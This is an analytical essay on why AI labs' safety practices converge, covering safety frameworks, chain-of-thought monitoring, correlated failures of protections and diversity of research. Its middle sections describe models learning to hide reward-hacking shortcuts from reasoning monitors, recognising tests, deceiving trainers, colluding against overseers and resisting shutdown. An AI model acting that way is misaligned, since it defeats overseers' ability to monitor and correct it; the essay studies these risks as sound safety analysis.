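People at the labs openly wanted everyone to adopt safety frameworks, which are company policies that tie safeguards to tests of how dangerous a model's abilities are. People at the labs also appealed for models' written reasoning to be kept readable, so that people can check it. By contrast, no lab asked its rivals to adopt preference training or sparse autoencoders.

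### From one policy to twelve

A company with a safety framework lists dangerous abilities, such as helping someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon, and tests its models for them. If a model has one of these abilities, the company must strengthen its safeguards before releasing the model, and sometimes before developing it further. Safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests and security to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

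METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published the first one that September, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024. Days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to produce one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve published frameworks and checks them for nine elements.

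| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| Plans to update the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

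Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 have all nine. The Canadian company Cohere has four. All the companies have plans for oversight and updates, perhaps because these require little of them. Fewer commit to halting development.

The table probably makes the first three frameworks look more typical than they are. An earlier edition, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), looked for what the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies had in common. Checking later frameworks for much the same elements shows how closely they resemble those three, but could miss anything new in the later frameworks.

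The companies also worry about similar dangers. Eleven of the twelve frameworks cover biological weapons, and eleven cover cyberattacks if Cohere's concern about malware counts. Six cover AI that automates AI research. Only Google DeepMind, xAI and the South Korean company Naver list misalignment or loss of control by name, and only Google DeepMind and Nvidia list manipulation.

Companies that name the same danger can still set different thresholds for it. OpenAI asks whether a model would give novices meaningful help with a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a free model already gives novices that help, an equally helpful new model would still cross OpenAI's threshold, but it might not cross Meta's, because it adds nothing unique. These differences preserve some variety, since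 a poorly chosen threshold at one company need not affect the others.

The frameworks keep changing too. In December 2025 Anthropic was on version 2.2, OpenAI on version 2 and Google DeepMind on version 3.0. Anthropic moved to version 3 in February 2026, adding a public roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports. It also dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists further changes, including updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

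### More work for evaluators

A company with capability thresholds needs a test for each one and has to repeat the tests as its models improve. It also needs people who can bring out everything a model can do, because a dangerous model may look harmless if testers use it badly. Frameworks therefore create steady demand for research on capability evaluations. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each have a team for this kind of testing, according to Arb Research.

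Most of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) follows the framework's list of dangerous capabilities. About 34 pages cover whether the model could help people make weapons, attack computers or manipulate others, and about eight cover how well the safeguards against misuse work. Another part covers loss of control and includes an assessment of the model's alignment. Page counts are a rough measure of emphasis and weak evidence of staff time.

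Anthropic's August report takes a different approach to misalignment. It argues, among other things, that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that its protections would probably prevent a catastrophe caused by misalignment it already knows about. Capability tests alone can't support these claims, so Anthropic also needs evidence from alignment research and monitoring. Two companies with similar frameworks can therefore need different kinds of research. Both reports also discuss a shared weakness, which is that models may recognise when they are being tested.

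Anthropic's roadmap shows how a framework can steer research in detail. One goal was to develop an internal method for finding prompts that get past the company's filters on chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays hundreds of outsiders to find such prompts. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met the goal with an automated system in October 2026, almost three months early.

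Cheng (2026) pointed out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that the roadmap had no goal for alignment in November 2026. Anthropic says the roadmap covers only some of its priorities, and it has several alignment teams, so the missing goal doesn't mean that the company neglects alignment. But a company can more easily promise progress in public when it has something like a bug bounty to measure that progress against, which alignment lacks.

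In principle, safety frameworks leave companies free to choose their safeguards. One company could train its model to refuse dangerous requests while another removes dangerous knowledge from its model, and both could satisfy the same threshold. The frameworks have more influence over which dangers companies study and what evidence they collect.

### Imitation, professional norms and law

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field become so alike, often without becoming more efficient. They described three pressures. Organisations that are unsure what to do imitate others that seem successful or legitimate. Professionals with similar training and contacts bring the same ideas of good practice to different employers. Governments, or others an organisation depends on, can force it to comply.

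Imitation under uncertainty seems to fit the early frameworks. Nobody had an established way to decide when a model was too dangerous to release, and OpenAI's policy came out three months after Anthropic's. OpenAI could see that a respected competitor had a policy, but three months was far too short to find out whether that policy had prevented any harm, so payoff-biased copying doesn't fit.

The labs also had professional ties. METR began as the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had set up an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to develop shared safety practices. These ties could have led to similar policies even if no company had copied another.

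Governments pressed AI companies from early on to publish their safety policies. The British government asked leading companies to do so before a summit in Britain in November 2023. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all did so that month. A graph of the number of published frameworks over time would therefore jump at the deadline, unlike the smooth S-shaped curve in the copying models.

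The promise to publish a safety framework wasn't binding, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six signatories that had not done so by late 2025, including Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI in China. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on its devices.

Legal requirements came later. California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework, and to describe how they set and assess capability thresholds. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Signatories must define measurable risk levels based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. All five large companies in Arb Research's comparison are subject to the California law, and four have signed at least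 the safety part of the European code.

These laws make frameworks harder to abandon than the other methods labs have copied. Google DeepMind could cut back on sparse autoencoders, but a company that no longer trusts capability thresholds must still explain publicly how it uses them. The European code allows some alternatives, since companies may also define risk levels by what a model tends to do or by estimates of the risk itself.

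Law also has the advantage of applying to companies that don't want to copy others. If safety depends mainly on the least careful company, a modest standard that every company must meet may improve safety more than an excellent one that only three follow.

### A race to the top

Anthropic wants its rivals to copy it, because it sees imitation as the way good practice spreads. The company says it hopes to inspire a "race to the top", in which AI developers compete to be the safest.

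Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave interpretability as an example in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Anthropic invested in the subject when it had no commercial use. Other companies then took it up, so Anthropic lost some of what had set it apart. Amodei considered this good for the field and said it gave Anthropic a reason to come up with something new.

If that is right, copying needn't eliminate a field's variety, because the company being copied keeps adding new practices. The simple formulas for copying leave this out. But the new practices would still come mostly from one company, and the others would copy its mistakes too.

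Some older industries deliberately encourage imitation. The World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose members run power plants, includes emulating best practices among its aims. Supporters of a race to the top add that if one careful AI lab built a safe system that was also a commercial success, other companies could no longer say that safety was unaffordable.

Sceptics say little such race has occurred. They accept that companies felt pressure to publish a framework, but see no sign of pressure to publish a good one. They also point out that the safety research that companies shared was mostly of little direct use in products. A company that solved the alignment problem might have to give competitors valuable secrets for the solution to spread, and nothing in companies' past behaviour suggests it would.

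Constitutional AI is a partial counterexample, since Anthropic published it even though it was useful in products. But it spread as part of a method that helped sell chatbots, so the sceptics' doubts apply more to practices that cost a company money or take up its time.

Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026, and Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. By METR's count, seven other companies' frameworks already included conditions for halting development. Anthropic evidently did not expect those conditions to hold its rivals back.

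In November 2026 Anthropic again tried to set an example by pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposed principles for legislation. If rivals delay their own models and lose significant sales as a result, that will be much better evidence of a race to the top than twelve published policies.

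### An appeal to keep reasoning readable

A language model can do only a limited amount of calculation before producing the next piece of text. To solve a hard problem, it writes down intermediate results and uses them in its next steps. Researchers call these notes the model's chain of thought. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that people can read the notes too, and may notice that a model is planning to deceive someone. OpenAI has caught misbehaviour this way while training a model. According to *Red Alert* (Marcus, 2026), OpenAI has also acknowledged that better monitoring might have prevented a security incident at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

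In July 2025 Tomek Korbak and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They argued that readable reasoning offers a valuable but fragile opportunity for safety. They asked developers to study how to preserve it, measure how well people can monitor each model, and report the results.

This safeguard needs to be common practice because payoff-biased copying works against it. A model that does more of its thinking without writing it down can perform better while being smaller and cheaper. Competitors would quickly notice that gain, but the loss of readability might go unnoticed until a monitor missed something important. A lab that kept its models' reasoning readable while others did not could fall behind, so each lab has more reason to keep reasoning readable if it expects the others to do the same.

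Conformity could help keep models' reasoning readable. In the simple model that adds conformity and payoff bias, a method spreads only if its payoff advantage, s, is greater than D(1 − 2p), where D is the strength of conformity and p is the share of labs already using the method. Suppose there are five equally influential labs and D is 0.2. If one lab switches to unreadable reasoning, p is 0.2, and the practice spreads further only if s is above 0.12. If two labs switch, s only has to be above 0.04. The formula is only a rough guide for so few labs, but it shows why the first lab to break a norm may have an effect out of proportion to its size.

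The norm came under strain within 14 months. In September 2026 *The Information* reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used recurrent depth, which lets a model repeat some of its internal calculations and so think more before it writes. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, feared that later models would use the technique much more and do almost all their reasoning without writing it down. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI was endangering a taboo that it and Anthropic had fought to establish, and that laws might be necessary to prevent a "race to the bottom", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026).

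Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's calculations was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. GPT-4, released in 2023, could do little in a single step, so Astra presumably still has to write down much of its reasoning. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny that Astra used the technique. The reply did not fully reassure critics, partly because some think no lab should give up any readability for better performance.

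Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. The paper asked companies to report how well people could monitor their models. Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies report this to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees the rules for these models. In DiMaggio and Powell's terms, a professional norm is acquiring legal force. A duty to report doesn't stop a company from making its models less readable, but it makes this harder to do without anyone noticing.

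### Training that hides shortcuts

If every major lab relies on reading its models' reasoning, a change that makes the reasoning less informative could weaken this protection at all of them. The labs have other monitors, including tools that turn activations into text, but readable reasoning would be hard to replace because checking it takes little effort and requires no theory of how the model works internally.

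New designs like Astra's are one way to lose the ability to monitor models through their written reasoning. Another is that a model might become good at controlling what it writes. In October 2026 Cheng noted that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at this than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the test for this ability didn't exist yet.

Ordinary training can cause the problem by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalized a model for taking shortcuts, or ways of getting a good score without doing the task properly, and mistakenly applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning. By the end of training, the model discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

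According to Google's safety report, which Cheng quotes, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common during the run. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The penalized run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

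OpenAI researchers had found a similar effect in 2025, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. When they penalised a model for writing about its intention to cheat, it learned to hide the intention and often kept cheating. Google cites its own result as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. A competitor that saw only the 61% drop might have thought the penalty worked and copied it.

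## Whether similar methods fail together

Similarity between safety methods matters only if it changes the chance of a disaster. Methods that look alike may break down under different conditions, and methods may also share a weakness without looking alike.

AI companies don't expect any single method to be reliable enough. They rely on defence in depth, which means using several protections so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Nuclear power plants work this way, with monitoring and emergency plans in case normal operation goes wrong. People often picture the protections as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, where an accident gets through only if the holes line up.

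### What a shared weakness costs

Suppose a lab has two protections that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail together 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If the failures are perfectly correlated, both fail 10% of the time, and the second protection adds nothing. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give an example with ten such protections. All ten would fail together once in ten billion times if the failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they were perfectly correlated.

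Most real protections probably fall in between. Say there is a 5% chance that a model has learned to deceive its trainers, which would defeat both protections. Otherwise each fails independently 5.3% of the time, which keeps its overall failure rate at 10%. Both then fail together about 5.3% of the time. Adding a third protection of the same kind lowers this only to 5.0%, and adding more can't bring it below 5%. Adding instead a protection that fails 30% of the time for unrelated reasons would lower it to 1.6%. This is why Dung and Mai think researchers should often prefer a method with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one whose weaknesses are common.

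### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

A failure mode is a condition under which a safety method may well stop working. Dung and Mai chose seven that could affect many kinds of method and considered which of seven techniques each one threatens. Three of the techniques have come up already: RLHF, RLAIF and debate. The other four are:

- **Weak-to-strong generalisation:** a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the model will do better than its teacher.
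- **Representation engineering:** researchers find patterns in a model's activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them.
- **Scientist AI:** a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions, with a stated degree of confidence, but has no goals of its own.
- **Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA):** a person splits a hard task into easier parts for AI systems to do, researchers train a new system to match the combined result, and the cycle repeats.

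| Failure mode | Techniques it threatens | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can't or won't accept the cost of safety, such as a less capable model | Scientist AI, IDA | Debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models start pretending to be aligned early in training | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
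| AI systems collude against the people overseeing them | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Something triggers emergent misalignment, such as training a model to write insecure code | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Models apply their safety training in dangerous ways in new situations | All except Scientist AI | |

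RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same six failure modes. RLHF has five of them. The sixth, collusion, doesn't apply because people make the judgements. IDA has two failure modes, and Scientist AI has one, plus two unclear cases.

Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to how labs build models today. A model first learns most of its abilities from a huge amount of text, and the lab then adjusts its behaviour with examples and feedback. RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation take little extra effort because they fit into this process, but they have its problems too. Emergent misalignment, for example, seems to involve "evil" personas that models learn from the text. All three techniques also need someone or something that can judge a model's work.

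Scientist AI and IDA would give models their abilities in a different way, which is also why they would make models less capable or take more work. Dung and Mai expect a Scientist AI to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. They know of no leading model trained with IDA, which would require a person to split up every task. A lab that copies whatever improves its rivals' products is therefore likely to end up with several of the techniques that sacrifice less capability and take less work.

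Representation engineering needs few resources but has different weaknesses from other methods. It has only two failure modes, because it changes a model's activations directly and doesn't depend on anyone's ability to judge answers. It shares only one failure mode with debate, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining the two. But it is still unclear whether debate works in practice or fits into the usual training process.

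### Checking the entries

The table rests on theoretical judgement. Dung and Mai did not test the techniques, and they describe their analysis as exploratory and highly uncertain.

Some entries in the table don't match the explanations in the text. The table lists IDA as safe from deception and collusion, but according to the text, the AI systems working on different parts of a task may be prone to both. Counting these would raise IDA from two failure modes to four. The table also marks extreme capability as unclear for Scientist AI, but it is a failure mode according to the text, because even a chatbot with no goals might manipulate people or help criminals. With both changes, the techniques that take more resources still have fewer failure modes than those that take less, but the gap is smaller.

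The claim that debate can withstand early deception also looks optimistic. It relies on mathematical proofs that honest debaters win under idealised conditions, which a human judge may not meet.

A simple count also treats all failure modes as equally likely and serious. High cost, unlike the rest, stops labs from adopting a technique but doesn't make the technique fail once they have. If a government paid for Scientist AI, as Dung and Mai suggest it could, that failure mode might disappear.

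The analysis covers only ways of building or training a model to be safe. It leaves out monitoring and safety tests, which Dung and Mai consider promising additions because they work differently. A lab's protections as a whole may therefore be less prone to fail together than its training methods are.

### Measured failures in software

Software engineers have measured how often supposedly separate protections fail together. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer uses the answer most of the programs give. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this with 27 programmers at two universities, who each wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance.

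Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the programmers. They ran 48 AI-written programs on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. With independent failures, the average group would have failed less than once.

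Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. AI labs that borrow one another's written rules for models could have the same problem wherever the rules are unclear.

Using different AI models somewhat reduces shared failures. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Letting five programs vote raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, the share was below 30%. The choice of model made much more difference than the programming language or the style of prompt, which had little effect.

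Different companies' models can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one set of tests, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models tended to agree more often when both were wrong. This is a problem for RLAIF even if models never collude, because an AI judge may not notice a mistake it would have made itself. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) also cites evidence that AI judges favour models similar to themselves.

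Safety protections may fail together less often than these programs, which all had the same job. A filter that blocks dangerous requests, for example, works very differently from a training method. But the programs were tested on random inputs, whereas a criminal trying to misuse a model, or a model trying to deceive its makers, would look for whatever gets past every protection.

### Checking with a different method

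Reis and La Cava (2025), in *Towards Integrated Alignment*, recommend what they call strategic diversity: a lab should not check a model with the same kind of method it used to align it. They warn that without a different kind of check, the process may be "doomed to success", and they compare it to cleaning a room full of insects. When the cleaner turns on the ceiling light, most of the insects run under the sofas, and the cleaner catches the rest. A health inspector who uses the same light then finds no insects, and would need to shine a torch under the sofas to find the ones that hid.

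In the run where Google accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning, for example, anyone who checked for shortcuts by reading that reasoning would have thought the training had worked.

Reis and La Cava divide alignment methods into those based on a model's behaviour and those based on its internal activity, and argue that labs should combine the two. They draw on the immune system, whose many cell types detect different threats, and on computer security, where companies use overlapping defences and independent audits. They also cite a team that uncovered a model's hidden goal by combining a sparse autoencoder with prompts designed to expose it.

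This is a set of principles with a few promising examples, and Reis and La Cava acknowledge the drawbacks. Running several methods takes more computing power, and people have to decide what to do when the results conflict. False alarms also add up. If five independent detectors each wrongly flag 2% of harmless answers, about 9.6% of harmless answers will get at least one flag. If the five always made the same mistakes, the figure would still be 2%.

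### The case for similar labs

The same arithmetic can make it safer for labs to resemble one another. A comment on an AI safety forum called it lucky that labs build AI in much the same way, with the same basic design, similar training data from the internet and the same main product, a public chatbot. Suppose there are four labs, each has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and one disaster is enough to ruin everything. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

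1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

If the risks are perfectly correlated, it is only 10%. Similar systems also make research easier because outside researchers can study one design and apply what they learn to every lab.

The average number of disasters is 0.4 in both cases, but with correlation, either all four labs fail or none does. This is an advantage if one disaster would be about as bad as four, as with human extinction. If the harm from each disaster adds up, correlation makes no difference to the average harm. And if the other labs could contain one lab's failure, it would be worse for all of them to fail at once.

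This argument doesn't contradict the case for defence in depth, because the two concern different kinds of variety. Defence in depth needs variety among the protections within a lab, while the forum argument is against variety between labs. Suppose each of the four labs has two protections that each fail 10% of the time, and a disaster happens at any lab where both fail. The chance of at least one disaster is then:

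| | Labs fail together | Labs fail independently |
|---|---|---|
| **Each lab's two protections fail independently** | 1% | 3.9% |
| **Each lab's two protections fail together** | 10% | 34% |

In the safest arrangement in the table, every lab uses the same two protections, and those protections have different weaknesses. Copying could lead to this if labs added one another's methods to their own. If they all copied several versions of preference training, they would be closer to the bottom-left cell, where the risk is 10%.

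Labs with similar methods won't necessarily fail together, because each lab makes its own mistakes and adjusts its models with its own data. But similarity could remove early warnings. If one lab's models misbehave first, the other labs can learn from it, but if all the labs' models have learned to deceive people in the same way, they might all behave well until it is too late to stop them.

### When one lab can rescue the others

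The reasoning so far applies when a lab's success protects only that lab. But if one lab finds a safety method that works, others may be able to adopt it before their own methods fail. It is then more valuable for labs to try different methods, because that makes it more likely that at least one of them will find a method that works.

Suppose four labs each use a method with a 90% chance of working. If they all use the same method, the risk of disaster is 10%. If their methods fail independently, there is a 34% chance that at least one fails, but only a 0.01% chance that all four do. Using different methods is therefore safer if, in at least 71% of the cases where some methods work and others fail, the labs whose methods failed get a working one in time.

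If each method has only a 20% chance of working, which may be more realistic for controlling AI systems much more capable than today's, a single shared method carries an 80% risk of disaster. With independent methods, there is a 59% chance that at least one works, and using varied methods is safer than sharing one if rescue succeeds at least 34% of the time. The case for trying different methods is therefore stronger when people are less confident in the current ones.

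Commenters on Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) disagreed about how likely one lab is to rescue the others. One compared each new AI project to drawing a ball from an urn that contains some dangerous balls, and wanted as few draws as possible, arguing that attack is easier than defence. One of the post's co-authors replied that a single responsible lab could help all the others, for example by sharing a solution or producing convincing evidence of danger. The co-author expected that, for the next few years, this help would matter more than the danger from one bad lab, but thought that this could change once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world.

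A rescue also depends on labs sharing what they find. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) points out that one lab can use safety knowledge without leaving less for others. But some safety methods also make models more capable, which gives companies and governments a reason to keep them secret. Companies may also spend too little on safety research because they hope to benefit from someone else's.

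Labs could all protect their current models with the same well-tested methods while their researchers work on different alternatives. The argument for similarity applies mainly to the systems that labs release, so it gives little reason for them to do the same research. Dung and Mai also recommend keeping some methods in reserve in case conditions change. For example, if models began to resist being shut down, labs could switch to a training method that makes this less likely, but they could do so quickly only if somebody had already developed it.

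## Copying compared with other causes of similarity

How to make safety research more varied depends on what made it similar. If labs copy one another's results, keeping teams apart for a while could help, as it did in Derex and Boyd's remedy game. But if the similarity comes from one foundation that pays for most of the work outside the labs, separation wouldn't help, and the foundation would have to change what it funds.

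### The cases side by side

| Practice | Who adopted it, and when | Visible payoff | What else could explain it | What happened to variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | Much of AI research, from 2013 | Far fewer errors in the 2012 ImageNet competition | Graphics chips, large datasets, company money | Fell, and had not recovered by 2021 |
| Preference training | OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind by 2022, Meta in 2023, then most of the industry | Chatbots that people wanted to use | A joint paper in 2017, staff who changed employers, demand for similar products | One family of methods dominates, in several versions |
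| Sparse autoencoders | Anthropic in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2024 | Features that people could interpret | Staff who changed employers, a shared theory about neurons | Seems to have risen after the 2025 retreat, and may have fallen again in 2026 |
| Safety frameworks | Anthropic and OpenAI in 2023, Google DeepMind in 2024, twelve companies by late 2025 | Almost none | Government pressure, advice from METR, later laws | Policies are alike, but safeguards can differ |
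| Keeping reasoning readable | Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind appealed for it in 2025 | Monitors caught misbehaviour during training | Current models have to write out hard reasoning | The norm came under strain in September 2026 |

None of the four safety practices spread because someone had shown that it would control a much more capable system. Every row of the table also has at least one explanation that doesn't require labs to watch one another.

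If labs adopted practices mainly for their visible benefits, the practices with the clearest benefits should have spread furthest. Preference training fits this pattern, but twelve companies adopted safety frameworks that had shown almost no benefit. Visible benefits may better explain which practices labs keep, since no major lab gave up preference training, while Google DeepMind soon cut back on sparse autoencoders.

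The table is a biased sample because all five practices in it spread, at least for a time. A proper test of whether labs copy practices that benefit them would also need to include methods that looked promising but that nobody adopted.

### Shared teachers

Many AI safety researchers learned the subject from the same people. Established researchers supervise newcomers in short training programmes, some of them at the labs, and newcomers often begin with the same few books and essays. Former students could then bring a mentor's favourite method to several labs.

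Some people in the field complain that newcomers must accept the standard arguments before anyone takes them seriously. Defenders usually reply that physics students don't work out physics from scratch either. But physicists can check what they teach against experiments, while much of AI safety still rests on arguments about systems nobody has built.

*Big Picture AI Safety* describes interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. When asked about the field's mistakes, the experts often named insularity and too little independent thought. Yet they disagreed with one another more than the interviewer had expected. Seven thought the first AI able to do almost all paid mental work would be much like current language models, and four thought it would be quite different. Seven found it at least somewhat plausible that a misaligned AI would take over, and two disputed this.

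The interviewer chose people partly for their different opinions, so the sample probably exaggerates disagreement within the field, but it also left out anyone who didn't take the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously. The experts were most enthusiastic about mechanistic interpretability, tests of models' behaviour, and governance research. So interpretability appealed to people with quite different views of the danger, in the same months that sparse autoencoders were becoming popular.

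Labs can employ people with similar training and still differ in their safety practices. Arb Research notes that the product director for GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had been involved in an alignment group at MIT. By late 2025, Zhipu still hadn't published the safety framework it had promised.

### A few large funders

A funder with strong preferences can narrow research even if no researcher copies another. Suppose half the researchers outside the labs depend on one foundation, and the other half are spread evenly over ten approaches. If the foundation also spreads its money evenly over the ten, the effective number of approaches is 10. If it funds only one of them, that approach has 55% of the researchers, the others have 5% each, and the effective number drops to about 3.1.

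The labs pay for preference training themselves, so philanthropy can't be the main reason they use it. Other agendas also have outside funders. According to a review by Arb Research, funders of unlearning include the MacArthur Foundation, the British and Canadian AI safety institutes, companies such as Google, and Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving also paid for the review.

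Philanthropy has more influence over researchers outside the labs, who are the most likely source of alternatives. This list names the funders but not how much each one gives, so we can't tell from it whether outside research is closer to 10 or to 3.1.

OpenAI and Anthropic also share investors. Eight, including Amazon, Fidelity and Blackstone, appear on Arb Research's partial lists for both companies. Investors want growth, which gives both companies a reason to prioritize safety work related to their products, though investors are unlikely to have views on specific research methods such as sparse autoencoders.

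### The same kind of model and the same kind of product

Nearly all leading models are Transformers trained on huge amounts of text, so a safety method that suits one usually suits the rest. Researchers also prefer methods they can test now. Two experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* thought the field should concentrate on language models even if human-level AI turns out to be something else, because nobody can study a design that doesn't exist yet. Another expert, Daniel Filan, recalled that many people once expected general AI to resemble AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, because it was the exciting breakthrough at the time. He wondered whether people were now making the same mistake with language models.

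The transformer design that labs share limits which methods are possible but does little to explain when labs adopt them. Transformers had existed for six years when sparse autoencoders became popular, and Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments with preference training didn't involve language models.

The design of current models explains the labs' shared reliance on reading their models' reasoning better than copying does, because these models have to write out hard reasoning whichever lab built them. A new design could weaken this protection at one lab, even if its researchers strongly support reading models' reasoning.

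The labs also sell similar products, which gives each a commercial reason to use preference training. Chinese developers offer a rough comparison, because many publish their models' weights for anyone to download. A developer can't filter requests to a model that runs on someone else's computer, and may earn nothing from that use. In late 2025, Arb Research found that Chinese companies often didn't try even ordinary safeguards to make their models safe.

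This is what one would expect if income from hosted chatbots pays for safety work, but the comparison is weak because many of the Chinese companies were also short of computing power and worked under different laws.

Incentives and copying often work together. A company learns what customers will pay for partly by watching a rival's sales, as Meta presumably did after ChatGPT. Labs working in isolation would probably still have discovered that customers like obedient chatbots, though some would have taken longer.

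### Independent discovery

Researchers who read the same papers and work on the same problem may independently find the same solution. For example, two papers on sparse autoencoders came out 19 days apart in 2023. Arb Research lists another example from 2025, a technique called inoculation prompting. A model that learns to cheat a little during training may become more inclined to misbehave in general. To prevent this, researchers tell the model during training to cheat in that minor way, so that cheating counts as following instructions.

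Two teams, with lead authors Daniel Tan and Nevan Wichers, published papers on inoculation prompting in 2025. Both titles begin with the technique's name, so the teams had probably been in contact before publication, even if each had the idea separately.

Independent discovery is a better sign than copying, because each discovery is separate evidence that the method is good. Suppose a method has a 50% chance of being good, and a team that tests it will adopt it 80% of the time if it is good and 40% of the time if it isn't. After one team tests and adopts it, the chance that it is good rises to 67%. After three teams have tested and adopted it separately, the chance is 89%. If two of the three only copied the first, the chance is still 67%.

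### AI assistants that give everyone the same advice

Researchers increasingly ask AI models to suggest methods, write code and run experiments. If the models give them all similar suggestions, their research could become more alike even if they never look at one another's work.

Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, simulated this with an NK model. A hundred agents, each standing for a research team, searched for the best combination of 20 yes-or-no choices. An AI assistant could advise on ten of these, such as how to analyse data, but not on the other ten, which stood for decisions like how to work with patients in a clinical trial.

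In each round, an agent had a 10% or 20% chance of looking at its most successful contact and copying that contact's whole solution if it was better. Otherwise the agent either consulted the assistant or tried changing one choice within its own expertise. The basic assistant advised every agent to use the ten computational choices of the agent currently doing best. Agents took the advice only if it improved their score.

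The results depended mainly on how separate the two halves of the problem were. Fazelpour and colleagues measured this as

ρ = links within a half / all links

In the main runs, the value of each choice depended on ten choices, including itself. All ten were in the same half of the problem at ρ = 1, but at ρ = 0.8 an average of two were in the other half, so advice about data analysis could be wrong for a team with an unusual trial design.

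When ρ was 0.8 or more, communities that used the assistant at low or moderate rates found better solutions than communities without one. At 0.7 or below, the assistant made little difference at best, and heavy use did harm. The assistant reduced diversity in every setting, by 25% on average. Diversity here means the number of choices on which two agents differed, summed over the whole search.

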